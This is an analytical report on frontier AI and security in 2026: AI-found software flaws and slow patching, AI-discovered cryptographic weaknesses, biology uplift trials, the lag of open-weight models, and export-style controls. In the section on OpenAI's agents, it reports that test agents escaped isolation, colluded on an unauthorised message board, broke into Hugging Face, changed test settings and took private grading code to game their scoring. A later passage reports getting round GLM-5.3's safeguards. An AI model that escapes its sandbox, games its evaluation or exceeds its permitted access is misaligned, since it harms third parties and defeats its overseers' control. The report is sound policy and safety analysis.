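This appears to conflict with the NCSC's statement on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two organisations may be counting different things. VulnCheck counts a flaw once, however many victims attackers use it against, while an agency that helps victims is more likely to notice the number of break-ins. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was in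 any case warning of a future rise. He attributed it to old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale, rather than to new methods of attack.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders can find the same weaknesses first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Its members and Anthropic have found many flaws, but fixing them has been much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the flaws it counted were marked as fixed.

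VulnCheck's review was critical, and the 4% figure probably understates the share of flaws that have been fixed. A maintainer may fix a flaw before anybody updates the ledger, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling Anthropic. Some reports may also be duplicates or too minor to matter. But even if the true share were five times as high, about four in five would remain open.

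Repair takes longer because people still do much of it. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install it. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers, and a hundred accurate reports from a model in one week would leave them with a hundred flaws to fix. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems.

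Well-staffed projects are coping better. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn, according to Horne. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update.

Slow repair weakens the argument that restrictions give defenders useful time, if defenders fix only a small share of the vulnerabilities they find in that time. Paying maintainers to write and test patches might improve security more than a longer restriction would, though nobody has published a comparison.

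### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through long tasks alone. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face. This was the best-known break-in of the year, and it involved no foreign or malicious user.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved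 the private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, which implies that a weaker model was enough for the attack.

The consulting firm Booz Allen treats the incident as the first time a model carried out a whole attack outside a laboratory, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, people chose the victims and supervised the work. But the incident is weaker evidence about well-defended targets. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests last summer, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

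A nationality rule could not have prevented the attack, and a rule about server location could have helped only if it also specified how securely the developer had to isolate the servers. A developer's own test environment is one of the most likely places for such an accident, since staff often switch off the safeguards there to measure what a model can do. Supporters of control can fairly reply that the Hugging Face incident proves the capability is dangerous. But the incident is a reason for better isolation, monitoring of agents during tests and a duty to report escapes, all of which would apply to an American company with only American customers.

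### The balance between attack and defence

AI helps both attackers and defenders find weaknesses, but attackers can act on them more quickly. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. An attacker loses little if an AI agent mistakenly crashes the target system, but a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems without checking the changes could do itself as much damage as a criminal would.

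Defenders also have the advantage of the source code and permission to look at everything, and they can search before an attacker arrives. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that nobody had noticed before and that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Mythos Preview found very little in curl. If that is because earlier tools had already cleared out most of the flaws, defenders who keep searching and repairing could eventually leave attackers with much less to exploit.

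That stage is still a long way off for most organisations, and for now the balance probably favours attackers. The advantage varies a good deal with the kind of attacker:

- **Ordinary criminals** already have plenty of poorly protected victims. AI lets them attack more of them at lower cost, and they do not need a frontier model to do it.
- **Intelligence services** already employ experts who can break into well-defended networks. A frontier model would let them attack more targets at once.
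- **Capable groups without such experts** may gain the most from the frontier. A company with good defences used to be safe from most of them, because few people had the skill to get in. If a model can supply that skill for $168, many more groups can try.

The last group gives supporters of control their best argument on cyber capability. That argument also has the least evidence from the field, because the NCSC's November account describes familiar weaknesses, not break-ins at hardened companies. Such break-ins might be rare, or the victims might not have noticed them yet. Without waiting to find out, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the day AISI released the Zero Energy results, calling them "a major step change" and telling organisations to reconsider their risks.

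Further laboratory tests could resolve some of the remaining uncertainty. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which would show how much the setup error mattered. AISI could also measure uplift by giving the same task to human teams with and without a model. But simulations cannot show how many people will try to misuse a model, how often its safeguards will stop them, or how quickly thousands of separate organisations will install patches.

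The most important missing test is one with an active defender. AISI said in April that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy has hardened systems, but nobody responds to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent more than 15 hours inside or trying to get inside. A good security team might notice an intruder in that time and shut it out, and a team with its own frontier model might do so within minutes.

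## What frontier models add to security-related science

AISI's ranges test whether a model can break into one particular network. A model that can do original research raises a wider problem, because it may find a weakness in the mathematics that nearly every network relies on. By December 2026 there was good evidence that frontier models had done original research in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The evidence that they make biological weapons easier to build is much weaker.

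### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Websites, banks and messaging apps protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, so Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI with enough mathematical ability might break public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first agreeing on a secret key.

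On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

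The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed, and a product can have them even if its programmers made no mistakes. Companies have to replace the algorithm rather than patch it, as they would an ordinary software flaw. Replacements already exist because governments have long expected quantum computers to eventually break much of today's public-key encryption. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, has approved "post-quantum" algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said the new weaknesses do not affect those algorithms. Both companies now plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

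American officials had revealed three days earlier that AI companies had made such discoveries. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The same day, it urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several kinds of encryption, including some widely used by websites.

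The two messages are compatible if the danger is slow to arrive, although Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took them as a disagreement between the NSA and the rest of the government. In the advisory reproduced by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation is already late if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the switch to post-quantum cryptography will take, and *z* is the number of years until a practical attack. With invented values of 10, 5 and 12, a message sent just before the switch is complete would need protection until year 15, but attackers could read it from year 12.

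Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He would not say which algorithms, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He too saw no immediate threat. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, so it provided a second expert opinion rather than making the discovery independently.

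Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that he and others had been briefed on "something" but did not say by whom. He advised people to assume the worst about anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key encryption. But according to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Prince's advice may have been a precaution, or the weakness may lie elsewhere. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complained that people were panicking because they lacked solid information, while the experts who could explain the problem kept quiet.

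### The lattice papers

Anthropic published a different set of cryptographic results on 30 November, five days before the joint statement. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Such a grid is easy to describe, but certain points in it are very hard to find, and several of NIST's post-quantum standards depend on that difficulty. These standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the encryption more efficient than it would be with unstructured lattices but may also make it easier to attack.

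An internal Claude model found the results, and Anthropic showed them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks before publication. The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Some of the other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

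CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains how the attack can be a major theoretical advance and useless in practice. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than experts expected as each structured component of the lattice gets larger, but that number is enormous from the start. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of NIST's standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need.

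A simplified comparison with invented formulas shows the effect. Suppose an old attack on a component of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 16 × (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^1024. At *n* = 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one takes only 2^2304. The new attack is faster for large components, but NIST's standards keep every component at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more of them.

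CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon, though whether improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break is an open question. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. The NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

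| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Cryptography affected | Some post-quantum systems | Some algorithms now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Methods | Published | Withheld |
| Assessment of the danger | Attack far beyond practical reach | No immediate and widespread threat |
| Advice | Continue the switch | Speed up the switch |

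Someone who confused the two discoveries and thought Anthropic had broken the new standards might put off adopting them and keep using the older algorithms that have the undisclosed weaknesses. The two were easy to confuse because the NSA gave no details and issued its warning two days after the lattice papers came out. Whitehouse had to explain that they were "not in the same ballpark".

### Two companies, one kind of result

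An order against Anthropic alone, like the one in June, would not have kept weaknesses of this kind hidden, because OpenAI also found some. The companies have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, one laboratory's discovery is a sign that others are close to making it. If not, there are probably more to find. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an Axios report that Google has also told the NSA of faster progress than expected in breaking encryption, though to a lesser extent than the other two companies.

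In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic then posted its own refutation and said one of its internal models had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI released its result.

An order against one developer can achieve little once several are close in capability. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance (an invented figure) of finding a given weakness within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is about 83%. If a government stops one laboratory completely, that chance falls only to about 76%.

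Real laboratories are not fully independent of one another. Anthropic and OpenAI hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and train on similar chips. Both are American, so the United States could restrict both at once. Their separate success is therefore strong evidence against relying on an order to one company, but weaker evidence about what a laboratory in another country could do.

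### Controlling a finding and controlling research

A government can try to keep a particular discovery secret, or it can restrict the people and models that might make the next one. Secrecy is the narrower measure. Officials limit who may read the finding and give defenders time to act before anyone publishes it, much as security researchers have long done with software flaws. The secret loses most of its value once organisations have replaced the affected algorithms, although messages already intercepted remain at risk.

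Secrecy has limits even then. Once someone announces that a weakness exists, other researchers know it is worth searching for, and they can infer roughly where to look from advice about which algorithms to remove. A rival can also reach the same result without stealing it.

The NSA has gone well beyond guarding the findings. Sources told Reuters, in a story carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The agency was also considering three kinds of rule:

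- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work.
- AI companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The account comes from two unnamed people, and the NSA did not respond to it.

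Of the three, the first-look rule comes closest to controlling a finding. A company could continue its research and report its findings. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to exploit a weakness before telling anyone how to fix it. The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for weighing secrecy against public safety when an agency learns of a flaw. Soghoian thinks this process is biased toward secrecy. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak publicly for the government.

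A clearance rule would instead restrict who may do the research, and it would bring back the June order's problem with foreign staff. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign researchers or reserve important work for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. The US government has rarely required clearances for theoretical science, and the only close parallel is its secrecy law for nuclear information.

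The strongest argument for the pause is that a model able to find one weakness may find another before anyone has fixed the first. Axios reported that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the labs' work. OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

The argument against state control is that American defenders would stop learning while others carried on. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

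A short pause to secure the findings and warn the people who run affected systems seems defensible. It becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, because researchers also need to test the replacement algorithms. CIRG asked AI companies to do this testing, and to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort each company had spent.

### Why research ability is hard to bound

A developer can train a filter to look for exploit code, though it will make mistakes. Research is harder to filter because the dangerous use of a result may not be apparent when someone asks the question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis belongs to the theory of computation, and its best-known problem is a logic puzzle, so an official listing dangerous cryptographic tasks in September would have had little reason to include that puzzle. But according to CIRG, researchers have already used OpenAI's refutation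 of the hypothesis to construct slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

In their joint statement of 2 December, the three US agencies traced the danger to frontier models' general ability in mathematics. They wrote that the models had solved some of the field's hardest open problems, and that this had "real implications" for cryptographic systems. To control that ability directly, a government would have to restrict mathematical skill that engineers, economists and students also use.

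Anthropic and OpenAI say they are taking a narrower approach, strengthening safeguards on both their public and internal models to keep the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards should stop many explicit requests to break a named algorithm. But a patient user could leave out the name and ask for a series of intermediate results that would each look like ordinary mathematics. A cryptographer checking a new design would ask for much the same help.

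Some results also need substantial human work before anyone can rely on them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The other improved an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data.

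The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states what people think it does. The difficulty of verification gives some protection against unskilled users, who may not know whether an attack produced by a model is real, but little against an intelligence service, which employs its own mathematicians.

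### Biology

A mathematical attack may be ready to use as soon as someone writes it down, but a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. A model's answers are therefore only part of what a biological attacker needs. Governments and suppliers can put controls on the other parts, for example by checking who orders sensitive materials.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helped novices with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet but no such models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

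The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished everything that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 7% to 14%.

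The result also does not establish how much a model would help an expert, who already has the manual skills and might want help planning or interpreting a failed experiment. Later models are far more capable than those of mid-2025. A new trial with current models and participants at several levels of experience would reduce the uncertainty, but laboratory trials take months and models change in the meantime.

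Developers therefore rely largely on their own tests. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows such reports closely, agreed with the November judgment but doubted that the tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

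These judgments do not contradict the trial, which used older models and measured how well beginners did hands-on laboratory work. But the company that sells the models made the judgments, and outsiders have no laboratory trial of either model to compare with them.

Chris McGuire worries that physical defences against biological threats take a long time to build. That is a reason to act on weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity, but it does not make nationality a better test of danger. The most useful safeguards recognise what a user is trying to make.

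### What wide access speeds up

Cryptographers learn to trust a system by trying to break it and failing. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI had become good at this at an ideal time, because the world was still choosing replacements for its old algorithms. If a model finds the fault in a proposed standard such as HAWK before anyone adopts it, nobody has to replace the standard later. In the best case, he wrote, people would gain real confidence in the systems that survived.

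The undisclosed weaknesses show the same benefit. They existed before any AI company looked for them, and a hostile intelligence service could have found them first and kept them secret. Because Anthropic and OpenAI found and reported them, governments could urge people to act quickly. This supports letting many skilled researchers use strong models, but it does not require letting every customer search for new attacks on the encryption banks use today.

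Knowledge of how a disease spreads also helps people design treatments. Dario Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he runs a company that would profit if he were right, and drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Even if the gain were much smaller, losing it would be a major drawback of a broad restriction.

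Google DeepMind has shown one way to spread such benefits without giving everyone an unrestricted AI research assistant. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. In 2022 the company made predictions for about 200 million proteins freely available, so biologists anywhere could look one up without running the system themselves. But researchers can use a database to answer only the kinds of questions its makers expected, and they still need a model for new ones.

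Filters like those on Fable 5 hinder such researchers by sending some of their biology questions to a weaker model, even when they have a good reason to ask. Checking credentials could restore access for many of them, since most biologists work for a university, hospital or company that can vouch for them. A rule that admitted only Americans would exclude laboratories abroad, including those closest to the next outbreak.

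## Whether one state can keep the capability from rivals

An order denying a foreign attacker one model achieves little if another model gives the same help. In tests Anthropic ran after the June order, all the other models tested reproduced the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's research. Several weaker models also found the same flaws as Fable 5, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

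The tests covered only a short list of flaws and one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its account omits the prompts and the number of attempts each model needed. The results give good reason to doubt that Amazon's finding justified an emergency order. But the tests did not measure Mythos 5's full ability, and an adversary might still have had no replacement for that.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) provides a harder comparison. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June, four days into the shutdown. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the software to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. A foreign attacker in June could have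 downloaded GLM-5.2 or used GPT-5.5, which, as Cody points out, the order did not affect, but either would have been clearly weaker than Anthropic's best model.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models in months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier.

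Epoch uses a lenient standard for open models. It counts an open model as matching a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of random resamples of the test results. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests and match each open model to the closed model it most resembles. The British results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The most recent estimate for cyber ability, from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an Epoch index made up only of cyber tests.

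| Tested by | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
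| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August) | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The overall figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that suspicion. The model matched the leading American models on public mathematics problems, but on a private programming test it scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. American companies also withhold some of their strongest models, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons.

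In cybersecurity, the gap is wider for long attacks than for short tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations. But Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar weakness, with the model often completing the early stages of an attack but never finishing one.

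Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better in July but was still well behind. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the browser software, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

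A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In the company's own tests, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities and trailed only those two on ExploitBench. In September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months before.

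In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party rejected the assumption that Chinese models stay "safely six months behind". The committees relied partly on a September report by an American developer that matches Anthropic's. Barry's estimate of six to seven months comes from a group with less at stake and covers a broader set of cyber tests. A reasonable estimate of the lag in cyber ability is four to seven months. This estimate doesn't cover break-ins at well-defended networks, because AISI has not yet tested any open-weight model on Zero Energy, the cyber range that OpenAI's Astra models solved.

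These measurements also leave out the effect of the closed models' filters, which testers usually switch off but a criminal has to get past. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing power.

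Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI puts the cost of a long run on one of its ranges at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Many criminals may therefore prefer an open model that is six months behind but does what they ask over a better closed model that refuses. An intelligence service with the time and skill to defeat strong safeguards has more reason to want the closed model.

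### Four routes to a rival

A rival can build the capability, download it, steal it or copy it through distillation. An access ban like the June order affects these routes very differently.

Rivals can develop strong models without access to American ones. Z.ai's founders started the company in 2019, and their group at Tsinghua University released its first GLM model in 2021. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives that long experience as the simplest explanation for the strength of Z.ai's new model. Z.ai was already on a US trade blacklist when it released GLM-5.3. An access ban might slow such a company a little, because Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their research, as Chris McGuire has warned. But a ban can also give rivals and their governments a reason to spend more.

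Downloading is the easiest route, and an American access ban cannot prevent it once a foreign company publishes a model. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, then released them under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that users can adapt and rename such a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Its report cites break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

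Theft of the weights would be the developer's worst loss, because the thief could run the full model without its filters or monitoring. A rival's lag would fall from months to the time it needed to set up servers. Rules about who may send prompts do not stop anyone from breaking into the machines that hold the weights. Better security would help, as would tighter limits on how many employees can copy the files. Excluding foreign staff would remove some potential spies, but a foreign intelligence service could still try to bribe or blackmail American employees.

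There is little public evidence on how often people try to steal the weights of frontier models. Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China will steal the laboratories' cryptographic work, and in July OpenAI's own agents ran commands on the company's research computers without permission. This does not prove that anyone has taken a model's weights, but it suggests that a government worried about rivals should at least inspect the developer's defences.

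Distillation is the route that an access ban can slow most, because the copier needs the original model's answers. It works in roughly this way:

1. The copier opens many accounts, often under false identities, and connects through intermediaries in other countries.
2. Automated software sends the model a very large number of questions, chosen to cover the skills the copier wants.
3. The copier keeps the good answers and discards the rest.
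4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers, usually together with training data from elsewhere.

The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations have found major Chinese developers using false accounts and proxy networks for this purpose. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. If so, cutting off those models' answers could lengthen China's lag. But developers who already use false accounts would also lie about their nationality, so a ban on foreigners would stop fewer of them than a complete shutdown or a good system for detecting bulk questioning. The committee also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and an access ban would not stop that trade.

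The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of developing by distilling Fable. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3's weak cyber results support allegations of this kind. A possible reason is that a distilled model learns only from the answers it sees. Fable 5's filters send sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older model, so somebody distilling Fable 5 would collect few of its best exploits. But a model built without distillation could also be poor at writing exploits.

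The dates are also a reason to be careful about how much distillation explains. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for about 18 days, roughly three in June and 15 in July. If Moonshot did copy Fable, it either worked very quickly or used Fable only to improve a model that was nearly ready. In the first case, even a short shutdown might delay a copier. In the second, a shutdown would make little difference to the finished product.

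An access ban works best against distillation. It gives little protection against independent development and none against downloads or theft of weights. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much of their progress comes from each route, and a single model may draw on all of them.

### What holds Chinese developers back

Chinese developers are short of computing power. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites an estimate that American firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while the Chinese company Huawei had a small but growing share. China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, so computing power is one of the few things needed for AI that other governments can withhold.

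The estimate appears to count chips by the nationality of the company that supplies them, so chips from the American company Nvidia would count as American even when they run in China. A Chinese developer can also rent machines abroad or use smuggled chips, which enforcers cannot track well at scale.

The shortage could last, because making advanced chips requires machines that China has trouble buying. Companies in the United States, Europe and Japan produce 89% of chip-making equipment by value, and the US government has worked with the Dutch and Japanese governments since 2022 to restrict sales to China. Controls on chips and equipment affect a rival's ability to develop its own models, which an access ban hardly limits.

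A follower seems to need much less computing power than a leader. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released nearly six months later, scored 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing power as OpenAI, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. A follower knows that the result is possible and can learn from published research or from the output of the leader's model.

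Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without training a new base model, which is the first and usually most expensive stage of development. The company said in a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which developers teach a model particular skills. If Z.ai's account is right, a shortage of computing power did not prevent a large gain in cyber ability.

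The shortage also limits how many copies of a model a rival can run. One attack needs little computing power, as the cheap runs on Zero Energy showed. A state would need far more to run thousands of agents that search all the software its enemies use or attack the mathematics of encryption. Limits on chips are therefore more useful against mass searches and large research projects than against a single break-in.

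### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep a dual-use computing technology from foreigners. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Mass-market software for foreign customers generally had to use keys of no more than 40 bits. That allows about a trillion possible keys, and an attacker with enough computers could try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so nobody could try all the possible 128-bit keys, which Americans were free to use at home.

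Published code soon undermined the control. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies spread to other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for several years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan and turn back into software.

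Foreign programmers didn't need the American code, because mathematicians had published the main methods in the 1970s. Two Australians, for example, wrote a free encryption library called SSLeay, which became the basis for the widely used OpenSSL. Foreign companies could sell products with longer keys than American exporters were allowed to offer. The export controls cost American firms sales without keeping strong encryption from people who wanted it.

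Washington also promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys. Few people wanted to buy it. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department. Cody attributes this change to officials realising that they could not contain published mathematics. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption that worked across borders. In 2000 the government removed most of the remaining limits on ordinary commercial products.

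Open-weight models are quite similar to 1990s encryption software such as PGP. Anyone can copy GLM-5.3, and its developer is outside the United States, so an American ban would mainly keep it from law-abiding Americans. The comparison is much weaker for a model like Mythos 5, which customers use through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could switch it off, but PGP's users had their own copies, which no official could disable.

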